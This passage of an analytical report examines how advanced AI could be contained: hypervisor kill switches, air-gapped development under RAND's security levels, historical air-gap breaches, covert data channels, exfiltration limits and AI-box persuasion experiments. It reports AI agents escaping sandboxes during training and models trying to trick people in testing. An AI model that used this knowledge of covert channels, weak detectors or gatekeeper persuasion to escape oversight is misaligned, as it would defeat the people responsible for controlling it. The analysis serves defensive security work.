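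The Guillotine paper does not give the interval between heartbeats, which would affect how often false alarms occur. Suppose that each supervisor core expects one heartbeat per second, a single missed heartbeat triggers a shutdown, and one heartbeat in a hundred million gets lost. One core would cause a false alarm about every three years, but a site with a thousand supervisor cores would have one almost every day. Waiting for several missed heartbeats in a row would prevent most of these shutdowns but delay a necessary one by a few seconds. False alarms could also make the site less safe, because five administrators have to approve every return to service. If they do that every morning, they may stop checking why the system went down.

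### Laws that would require it

A company can avoid these safeguards by running its model somewhere else. Mickens and colleagues therefore want the law to require a Guillotine-style hypervisor for models that pose systemic risks, a category that already exists in the European Union's AI Act. Regulators could read source code to check that a model was written for Guillotine, and request cryptographic evidence over a network that the model is running on approved hardware and software. Inspectors would also visit, much as they do to verify nuclear arms treaties, to check that the seals are intact and that the machinery for cutting cables and destroying the site still works.

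Companies would pay more to run their models this way. Mickens and colleagues suggest giving them a safe harbour in return, which is a legal rule that reduces a company's liability if it followed best practice and caused harm anyway. The rule would give companies a reason to cooperate, but it could also leave the victims of an undetected failure with less compensation.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype that could support the remote part of such inspections. It checks each action of an AI agent against a list of permitted actions and keeps a signed record that several regulators can verify without seeing the model's weights. Producing the evidence added less than 1% to the running time. However, Duddu and colleagues designed the prototype for agents misled by malicious web pages or documents, and they assume that the model itself comes from a trusted source, whereas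 Guillotine has to produce reliable evidence about a model that may be trying to deceive the inspectors.

### The missing detector

The isolation levels help only if somebody notices that something is wrong. Guillotine relies on a misbehaviour detector for this, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box. They say it could contain, for example, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, or software that watches the model's internal activity and interrupts dangerous patterns. The supervisor can supply the data for any of these, but the design doesn't specify how to decide which patterns are dangerous.

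Emergency shutdown is routine in other industries. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A refinery can check pressure and temperature against known limits, but the instruments monitoring an AI may all show normal readings while it writes misleading advice.

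Engineers at Edera, a company that sells hypervisors, raised a similar objection after discussing the paper. Mickens and colleagues accept that the best detection methods depend on the model. Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* argues that this undermines the aim of a general containment system, since every new kind of AI might need different monitoring. The engineers also pointed out that an AI agent with permission to change software or send emails can do harm without leaving its container. Probation could withdraw those permissions, but only after someone became suspicious.

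Edera was less convincing when it compared the drastic measures to science fiction. The first four levels don't require burning down a building, and unplugging a network cable is ordinary engineering. Edera liked the idea that a hypervisor for AI could be much simpler than a general-purpose one, and the company sells something similar.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier was more welcoming. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* that many AI safety policies lack robust technical enforcement and that Guillotine's mechanisms could work against malicious AIs. Readers of his blog were more doubtful. One raised Lampson's old problem of covert channels and argued that nobody can defend against undiscovered types of attack. Another thought an AI this dangerous should be air-gapped from the start. A third, though, compared the idea favourably to a blow-out preventer,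 which seals an oil well that gets out of control. None of Guillotine's three authors replied there.

The reader Jesse Thompson predicted that laziness would eventually lead people to let the AI run its own containment. There is already a mild example in *Airlock*, a paper that describes a new system for containing AI agents. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) report that they used Anthropic's Claude models to help debug code, and that they checked everything the models produced.

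### What others have built since

Mickens and colleagues did not build Guillotine or measure its performance. They described their discussion as speculative because the kind of AI they wanted to contain did not yet exist. Eighteen months later, Abdollahi and colleagues cited an OpenAI report on agents that had escaped from several sandboxes during training, a stage that Guillotine's threat model leaves out.

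The original Guillotine design needs processors with separate memory and wiring for the model and its supervisor, which ordinary processors lack. *Governed MCP* (2026), which proposes controls on the tools that AI agents use, wrongly describes Guillotine as running on ordinary processors, with custom chips as a later step.

Airlock is closer to something people could use. It puts the agent in one protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and relies on the processor's security features to keep them apart. All the agent's network and file requests go through the supervisor. Even if the agent takes over its own operating system, it cannot change the supervisor's rules or erase the log. NVIDIA sells a product that uses the same basic idea, a separate chip called BlueField that monitors a server and enforces policies in isolation from the server's own software.

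The Airlock prototype also provides some evidence on Edera's warning that sending every request through a supervisor could create a bottleneck. When Abdollahi and colleagues tested it on a small development board, file performance and the delay for short network messages worsened by less than 15%, but network capacity fell by half or more. They judged that this had a limited effect on typical agent tasks. Guillotine would also send the model's GPU requests through the supervisor, and that traffic could be far heavier, so Edera's objection still stands.

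Airlock does not eliminate covert channels based on timing, partly because both virtual machines can run on the same processor. It also does not assess the intent behind an action that the rules allow. The threat models of Airlock and KNOX both exclude physical attacks, so neither project tests Guillotine's cable switches or its protection against a technician who has changed sides.

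## Developing frontier models on air-gapped networks

Guillotine leaves a model online until something goes wrong. Under other proposals, companies would develop their most capable models, known as frontier models, on networks with no outside connection and decide afterwards who may use them. Most of these proposals grew out of worries about spies, but a network that keeps spies out can still leave an AI many ways to do harm.

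### Who the air gap is for

RAND, a US research organisation, defined five security levels for AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), drawing on interviews with 32 experts. Each level is meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before, and Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop the world's most capable states even when stealing the weights is a top priority for them. RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined state. For SL5, it therefore recommended keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, which would also host training and any research that needs direct access to them. Customers could use a finished model only through tamper-proof devices of a kind that RAND did not believe anyone had built. The study covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so it does not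 address an AI that misleads its own developers.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner built on RAND's work. He wanted models to be trained and run in fully air-gapped data centres, guarded like the most secure military bases. He mainly feared that China would steal the weights of an AI able to do AI research and use it to catch up. He also wrote one sentence about a rogue superintelligence escaping, saying people would feel stupid if this happened because nobody had first built and tested it on an air-gapped cluster, but he listed no measures specific to that danger.

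Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs elsewhere that use more than a set amount of computing power. The facility's air gap is meant to prevent theft, misuse and accidental leaks, while the institution as a whole is also meant to stop an AI from breaking out. Its staff would stop training if they saw signs of dangerous capabilities, and would build more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe. MAGIC is the only one of these plans that would change how people develop AI as well as where they do it.

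The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning RAND's top security level into requirements that builders could follow. On its page at the Institute for Security and Technology, the group calls for both "strong security and containment of frontier AI development". Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out. The draft relies on defences against foreign states also working against such a model, and does not yet include measures specific to misaligned AI.

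### Where the two purposes pull apart

An air gap stops an AI from sending its weights over the internet, just as it stops a thief from taking them that way. But a thief wants a particular file and has to start from outside or bribe someone inside. An untrustworthy AI already runs on the most sensitive machines in the building, where people read what it writes.

The Task Force's draft describes a system with two layers. The outer layer is an air-gapped network that can span several sites joined by encrypted lines. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, each in a single building, which hold the weights and run only code that the company has tested and signed. When an AI designs research experiments, its code runs in confined environments in the outer network, without a full human review. This is reasonable as a defense against theft, because the unreviewed code stays outside the enclaves, but less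 so if the AI is the adversary. To sabotage its successor's training, an AI would need access to research code and results, not to its own weights.

Thiergart and colleagues also want AI chips that can deny the host computer access to their memory, even if an attacker controls the host. Guillotine depends on nearly the opposite, a supervisor that can pause the model and read its memory at any time. A designer could probably have both by putting the monitoring tools inside the protected area, but a thief could then attack those tools, and somebody would have to check and sign them too.

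A similar conflict arises over the AI's written reasoning. The draft suggests removing the "thinking" text that a model produces before its answer, so that less data leaves the enclave and there is less room to smuggle out weights. But a researcher who suspects the model of deception would want to read that text, so a containment design would have to keep it somewhere and assign someone to read it.

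Background checks on staff can find an engineer with gambling debts or ties to a foreign government, but they don't identify loyal, competent people who will believe a well-written false result.

### Bringing in data and software

Training data is fairly easy to bring into an isolated network, despite its size. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than ten terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Training an agent to use websites is harder, since its developers would need to copy or imitate the sites inside the network.

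One option is a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. It can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiver cannot confirm that anything arrived, so the sender has to repeat the data or add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair errors.

A diode pointing inwards can deliver a dataset without opening a route for the weights to leave, but it can also deliver a malicious file. RAND suggests using outward-pointing diodes to send logs from the monitoring system to a separate network that is otherwise air-gapped, so that nobody can edit them afterwards. This would help investigators who distrust the AI as well as those looking for a spy. However, a diode doesn't check content, so a log can still carry a message.

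Under the Task Force's draft, all outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software then checks its content for poisoned training examples, jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model ignore its restrictions) and other attacks. Clean data goes through, while suspicious data stays in quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The company also records which version of the detector checked each item, so it can rescan old data when detection improves.

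Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. This is a large gap in the plan, because malware has reached isolated networks before. The filter also searches only for attacks on the model, which are at most one of the things it would need to catch to contain an AI. Chalmers worried about ordinary information that would help a system understand and manipulate its keepers. It is hard to see how anyone could remove that information from a language model's training text and still have a useful model.

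Software may be harder to screen than data. IFP, a US think tank, reports that leading AI companies' codebases can run to billions of lines. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other packages. An article in Intelligence Community News describes a newer problem on classified networks. AI coding assistants now choose some of the packages that developers bring across the gap. Because the assistants work from an old snapshot of available packages, they can't tell a genuine package from a recent imitation with a similar name. Developers provided an unplanned check when they typed the package names themselves.

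### What a limit on outgoing data protects

Results still have to come out, and here the plans exploit the size of the weights. If the only way out is slow enough, a thief who gets past every other defence still needs a very long time. The minimum time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the link. Two terabytes is 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, so at one megabyte per second:

2 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 23 days

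At one kilobyte per second the answer is a thousand times longer, about 63 years.

But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a copy with only four bits per weight can still perform well, and that stealing as little as a quarter of some models might be dangerous. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a two-terabyte file shrinks to 500 gigabytes, and a quarter of that is 125 gigabytes. The table also includes 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example limit for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights.

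| Speed of the link | All 2 TB | Four-bit copy, 500 GB | A quarter of that copy, 125 GB | A 100 KB program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 6 days | 1.4 days | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 KB per second | 63 years | 16 years | 4 years | 100 seconds |
| 400 KB per hour | 571 years | 143 years | 36 years | 15 minutes |

As with a slow covert channel, a limit that keeps the weights from leaving does little to stop small amounts of data. Even the slowest link in the table can send out a small program in a quarter of an hour. Research secrets also get out easily, and RAND points out that an engineer can carry a model's architecture out in their head. The limit's only value against a rogue model is that it stops the model from sending a copy of itself through that link.

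At Security Level 4, RAND suggests letting out no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year, with the limit enforced by hardware such as a low-capacity cable. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so the 125-gigabyte partial copy could leave in 15 months. But RAND also says companies should assume the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, which would tighten the limit to at most 10 gigabytes a year.

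At SL5, up to 50 gigabytes may leave the isolated network each month by any means, including disks and paper. At that rate, the partial copy could leave in two and a half months. The weights are protected by the rules for each transfer. Several people must approve it, transfers should be rare, and each storage device can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. The monthly cap would not protect the weights if reviewers got used to approving a disk every week.

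One of RAND's examples for Level 3 is inconsistent. It proposes limiting total output to, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month, with perhaps 50 accounts. If everyone used the full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave the network in a year.

Experts disagree about how much a tight limit would interfere with normal work. One kilobyte per second, shared among a thousand researchers, gives each of them about one character per second, which is slower than most people type. Thiergart and colleagues would avoid much of this interference by doing more of the processing inside the enclave and sending out only summaries, or plans that weaker models outside can carry out. Their method relies on the weights being far larger than the output anyone needs. RAND's experts argued heatedly about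 rate limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would not work and would seriously damage legitimate use.

Splitting training between sites is harder still, because computers that train one model together normally exchange large updates constantly. The draft does not allow direct network connections between Weight Enclaves, so anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about having couriers synchronise the sites once a day, and they ask for better ideas.

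### Staff and repairs

Under these plans, staff would work in something close to a SCIF, the type of secure room where US officials handle intelligence secrets. The Task Force's version generally has no windows and allows no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding blocks radio emissions, and separate power equipment keeps eavesdroppers from learning anything from the electricity supply. Staff enter through interlocking double doors. Only people with the highest clearance may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

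RAND would add armed guards and frequent inspections of every device for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden electronics. Even at Level 3, it would let only about 50 people work with the weights on an isolated network and only 20 copy them. Its experts disagreed about such numbers more than about most other topics. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unrealistic.

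These rules would be most disruptive when equipment needs urgent repair. At SL5, nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a fault that has stopped everything, so a visiting technician could not plug in the manufacturer's laptop. Idle chips are expensive, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the cost of lost computing time already complicates decisions about containing a security problem.

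One of RAND's tests would be useful whatever the air gap is for. The security team places a program inside the protected area, where it keeps trying to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. If the program ever succeeds, there is a connection that nobody knew about, which an AI could have used as easily as a spy.

### o3 at Los Alamos

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived under armed escort at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico with locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), the company had to deliver the weights by hand because Venado, the supercomputer that would run the model, is on a classified, air-gapped network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that o3 was running on Venado. Scientists from three US nuclear weapons laboratories share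 the machine, and their work includes studying how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats.

A frontier model can be useful without internet access. Once the weights and the software to run them are on an air-gapped network, scientists can ask the model questions and keep the answers on that network, taking out only what they choose.

Developing a model takes a constant supply of new data and code, and hundreds of researchers trying out ideas. Los Alamos needed neither, because OpenAI had already trained the model with its usual tools and staff before it was taken there. Los Alamos probably also lacked the computing power for training. RAND cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for training GPT-4, so even a model of that older generation might have occupied Venado's 2,560 main chips for roughly a year.

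An isolated copy also goes out of date. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, which announced the project, OpenAI expected to install o1 or another model in the same series. By the time of the delivery, OpenAI had o3, and replacing o3 with a newer model would require another trip.

The air gap in New Mexico protects nuclear secrets, including from OpenAI, and was not there to contain o3. Other copies of o3 were running on connected servers for ChatGPT users, so the isolation did not limit what the model could do elsewhere, and a thief could have tried to steal one of those copies instead. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for more air-gapped AI in sensitive settings for much the same reason, to protect the user's data from the cloud services that normally run these models.

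### Preparations in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, AI companies were far from developing their models on air-gapped networks. In *Security*, a talk from May of that year, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A year later Ziyad Edher, who works on infrastructure and security at Anthropic, gave a talk called "So you think you can airgap? (No.)" at the BSides security conference in San Francisco. According to Conference Intel's summary, a true air gap is impractical because Anthropic's researchers work remotely, and Edher explained how the company protects its multi-terabyte weights without one. He assumed that the company could not fully trust even its own computers.

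The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but it does not expect them to isolate themselves now. Its draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Senior security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. It is aimed at companies close to automating AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would remove one of the strongest commercial reasons to stay connected.

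Governments were also at the planning stage. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop that month included a talk by Lisa Thiergart on the SL5 draft and another talk on a standard for RAND's less demanding Level 3. Some people called for air-gapped testing after the escapes of July 2026, but a standard for data centres does not oblige anyone to disconnect one from outside networks.

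### The cost of working behind the gap

A software developer who spent about six years working on an air-gapped network, and who also drew on experience in the Israeli military, agreed in an online discussion that the work is annoying but said it is quite possible. The developer thought a company could make it far more comfortable by starting early. If the ban on working from home caused trouble, managers could allow exceptions while they tried out a second secure office near where people live. In an emergency, the developer expected the security team to forbid any exceptions.

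Another participant replied that isolation hurts productivity more as AI tools improve. An engineer at an AI company could use the company's own models inside the network, but every other product would need dedicated computers and a special agreement with its supplier. The developer accepted that productivity would suffer but still thought isolation was worthwhile. A third person, who had left a career in formal security, had heard such plans before and predicted that nobody would adopt RAND's isolation and supply-chain rules. This person thought the rules were necessary but would not stop a top-priority operation by a major state.

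None of them measured the loss, and neither did Aschenbrenner, whose 10% slowdown is an illustration. A slowdown of that size would put a company about five weeks behind an equally good rival after a year. He called this a tragedy of the commons because each company loses by accepting the delay alone, but the United States gains if all of them accept it. He argued that keeping 90% of the country's speed is better than letting China steal everything. If isolation halved the speed of research, the company would be six months behind after a year, and the argument would be much harder to win. The Task Force's ban on interactive coding near the weights, for example, could slow interpretability researchers by much more than 10%, since much of their work involves noticing something odd and immediately trying something else.

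His argument also depends on the security working. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's estimate that China would probably still get the weights if a private company made an all-out effort by itself, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. A company acting alone might therefore accept all the drawbacks of isolation and still lose its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* likewise expects that the highest levels of protection for the secrets behind the models could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and communication, and that some measures might need government support.

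Companies have less to gain from isolating an AI than from stopping thieves, because keeping the weights secret protects their product, while most of the benefit of stopping a rogue AI goes to everyone else. A company that uses an air gap may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Like Babcock and colleagues, Hausenloy and colleagues expect competition to discourage such precautions. They propose ending that competition, but do not say how to persuade states to agree. They also concede that one central institution might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories could replace it. A network would restore some of the variety in research, but it would also mean more sites to guard and more staff for an AI or a spy to manipulate.

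## What breaches of air-gapped networks show

Governments, armed forces and industrial plants have kept sensitive computers off the internet for decades, and attackers have sometimes reached them anyway. This history is the best evidence of how strong an air gap is in practice, but it needs care when applied to a contained AI, which would be trying to get out, because the attackers were people breaking in.

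### Natanz and the Pentagon

The best-known of these attacks used Stuxnet, malware whose likely target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) of the security company Symantec, describes a program built to change the code on industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and to hide the changes from the equipment's operators. The computers connected to the controllers had no internet access. In iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, Hogan, also of Symantec, could only guess that somebody had persuaded a plant employee to use infected media such as a USB drive.

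Stuxnet kept a log of the computers it had passed through, which helped researchers reconstruct its route. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* reports that Symantec collected 3,280 samples, representing about 12,000 infections, and traced every infection to one of ten machines. Those machines belonged to five organisations in Iran, and MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) dates the attacks on them to between June 2009 and May 2010. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) explains that, according to the log, all the infections began outside the Natanz plant, although early stories had suggested that Stuxnet escaped from it.

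According to Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet*, the attackers infected contractors, who had weaker security than the plant but legitimate access to it. Sooner or later the contractors carried the malware in on their own devices and USB drives, so the attackers didn't have to get through any firewalls or data diodes. This approach also took patience. Symantec later found a version that was in development by November 2005 and in use two years later. The attackers also couldn't confine the malware to its target, and by the end of September 2010 it had infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide.

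Sabotaging an air-gapped system, unlike spying on it, does not require getting files back out. Once Stuxnet was on the controllers, it could do damage without sending anything out of the plant. It also misled the operators about the state of their equipment, which is the failure Babcock and colleagues wanted to prevent when they asked for logs that a contained AI cannot falsify.

The US military's most serious breach needed far less skill. In 2008 someone in the Middle East used a flash drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one, and the drive also carried a worm across. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, said the department had not previously thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks, according to CHDS, a US centre for homeland security education. Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) describes the worm as relatively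 unsophisticated, and Threatpost reported it was a variant of an older one.

Accounts differ on how much harm the worm did. The Associated Press (2010) quoted Lynn as writing that it had created a base from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers, while Threatpost reported that data had gone there. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reports that people close to the case were not convinced. If they were right, an ordinary worm may have entered classified networks without anyone aiming it there.

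The Pentagon banned all removable storage. It later lifted the ban, presumably because people still had to move data between networks. It also sped up the installation of software that detects threats on individual computers and made security training mandatory.

### Seventeen attacks by USB drive

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known malware framework (a set of programs that work together) built to communicate with air-gapped systems. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, as the malware at Natanz and the Pentagon did. ESET found no actual or suspected case of malware using a covert physical channel such as sound or radio. All 17 frameworks were for espionage, and at least one also carried out sabotage.

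Most of the frameworks let attackers work remotely. The attackers infected an internet-connected computer, and staff unknowingly carried the malware across the gap on USB drives they used on both sides. A few attacks involved no connected computer, and the attackers seem to have had a helper on site. About half the frameworks could send information out but could not receive new orders, so they carried out fixed tasks, usually finding and copying files.

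After the review, ESET described a group called GoldenJackal that had also used USB drives to attack a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and a government organisation in the European Union between 2022 and 2024. ESET found it unusual that the group had built two separate sets of tools in five years, because attacking an air-gapped network takes far more resources than attacking a connected one.

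The figure of 17 can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many air-gapped networks there are or how many attacks on them failed. Many successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since ESET learns about new malware from computers that report back to it, and air-gapped computers don't. The oldest known sample dates from 2005, but the public first heard of it in 2014, according to SecurityWeek. A covert radio signal would probably be harder to discover afterwards than a file on a USB drive, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, attackers had little reason to try such methods while USB drives kept working.

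A USB drive is also by far the best of these channels for stealing weights. RAND's warnings imply a partial copy of 125 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model, and that would fit on a single drive.

### Sound, heat, light and radio

Laboratory researchers have shown that exotic channels can leak data from offline computers. Many of the demonstrations come from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier, 2018) describes a few of them, in which a computer leaked data through fan noise, changes in air temperature, and a blinking light that a drone filmed from outside a window. *LED-it-GO* (2017), one of the group's papers, lists the top speeds and distances that researchers had reached by then. *DiskFiltration* (2016) gives more exact figures for the channel between loudspeakers and microphones.

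The table compares these speeds with the sizes of a hundred-character message (800 bits) and the 125-gigabyte partial copy (10<sup>12</sup> bits).

| Channel | Top speed | Distance | Time for the message | Time for the partial copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 4,800 bits per second | 5–10 m | 0.2 seconds | 7 years |
| Light from a hard-drive indicator | 4,000 bits per second | Line of sight | 0.2 seconds | 8 years |
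| Loudspeaker to microphone | 20 bits per second | 20 m | 40 seconds | 1,600 years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | About 15 m | 53 minutes | 127,000 years |
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | 4 days | 14 million years |

The times for the partial copy assume a single transmitter that runs without stopping or making errors. A hundred computers sending by radio in parallel would need less than a month, if a receiver could separate their signals, so a large data centre shouldn't rely on the slowness of one machine. Every channel in the table except perhaps heat is fast enough to matter for sending messages.

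These channels also work only if the isolated computer is already running the attacker's software and a suitable receiver is close by. The loudspeaker channel requires both speakers and microphones, which *PowerHammer* (2018) notes are less common in secure environments. The SL5 Task Force's proposed ban on windows, phones and cameras would remove many of the possible receivers.

Shielding does not block every channel. *ODINI* (2018) describes using magnetic fields to get data out of a computer inside a Faraday cage. Distance helps more reliably. Most of the channels also carry data only outwards. *BitWhisper* (2015), which introduced the heat channel, presents two-way communication as new, but its method worked only between adjacent computers. Malware behind a wall could therefore send a short message but would rarely get a reply.

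### The AI-box experiments

Text on a screen is a much easier way to reach someone. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began playing the part of a confined AI to test whether it could persuade a person to release it. The other player, the gatekeeper, was sure that nothing an AI could say would make them do so. They talked over a private text channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if they had not let the AI out by the end.

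Yudkowsky won both. He then played three more games for stakes in the thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two.

The first two games had hardly any rules besides the time limit and secrecy, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards. The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. Only a voluntary, knowing release counts, so the AI player does not win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

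Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. A summary on the forum LessWrong reports that Justin Corwin won many, but not all, of 26 games as the AI, playing without a time limit against people he had approached himself. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and proposes changes to the rules. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper describes giving in. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player failed and the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. One participant in the discussion of that game had never lost as a gatekeeper. Another suggested deciding beforehand to answer every argument with the same refusal, although this makes the two-hour game boring.

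All of this is weak evidence about real gatekeepers. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His five games weren't a fair sample, since he chose his opponents, and players with a surprising result have more reason to write about it. Even in a fair sample, three wins out of five would be compatible with any true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody else can check whether the winning arguments would work on a trained guard or depended on the game. *Levels of superpersuasion* raises the objection that the gatekeepers knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and not guarding a superintelligence. It adds that human prisoners generally can't talk their way out of prison.

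Some intelligent adults typed the words against a human opponent after firmly deciding not to, so the games do refute the claim that none ever would.

The rules also leave out much of what a real developer could do. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may declare that the week has passed, so the gatekeeper gets no real pause. The gatekeeper also may not consult actual friends. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers, similar to Guillotine's five votes out of seven, but said he did not have time to run the test himself.

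### Controlled studies of persuasion

More recent experiments have large samples and published methods, although none of them involves releasing an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that language models were more persuasive than people who were paid for persuading others. But the people the models tried to persuade complied less over repeated interactions, once it became clear that the AI was unreliable. A gatekeeper who has caught the AI in a lie may be harder to persuade, but an AI trying to get out would have a reason to be reliable until a lie could get it released.

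*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

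| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for hours, and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

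The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

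This suggests that slowing the AI's replies would be a practical measure for gatekeepers, but the limit would have to be very tight. At 51 words every 92 seconds, or about 27 bits per second counting six characters to a word, the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour allows more than 30 times that rate.

A compulsory delay before any release might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Nobody measured it after a day or a week, so we can't tell from this result how long the delay should be.

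Deciding to release an AI is very different from shifting 13 points on a policy question. Participants in these experiments risked nothing by changing their minds, whereas a gatekeeper has training, a job to lose and good reason to be suspicious. However, the conversations lasted minutes, and a gatekeeper might work with the same AI for years. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a trusted adviser because of invented evidence, but probably could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. If that is about right, the greater danger is that a gatekeeper will agree to something that seems only a little irregular, rather than to freeing the AI.

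Some current models will argue for such things on request. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control in only 15–20% of cases, up from about zero for earlier models. Models have also attempted deception without being asked. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes the UK AI Security Institute's announcement that two models had tried to trick real people during testing.

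### From malware to a contained AI

Getting in was the hard part for people who attacked air-gapped networks. The makers of Stuxnet needed years of work and a chain of contractors to do it. A contained AI is already inside, so a defence that mostly keeps things out, such as an inward-pointing data diode with a filter in front of it, does little to contain the AI.

All 17 frameworks ESET analyzed had people outside the network who wrote the software, collected the stolen files and knew what to do with them. An AI may have no one outside. If it sends a message through fan noise, there is probably no microphone to pick it up and no accomplice to act on it. The AI would first have to recruit someone, and the easiest people to reach are those who read its output. Covert channels are therefore less of a concern when an AI acts alone than when it has a human ally, such as a thief who wants the weights.

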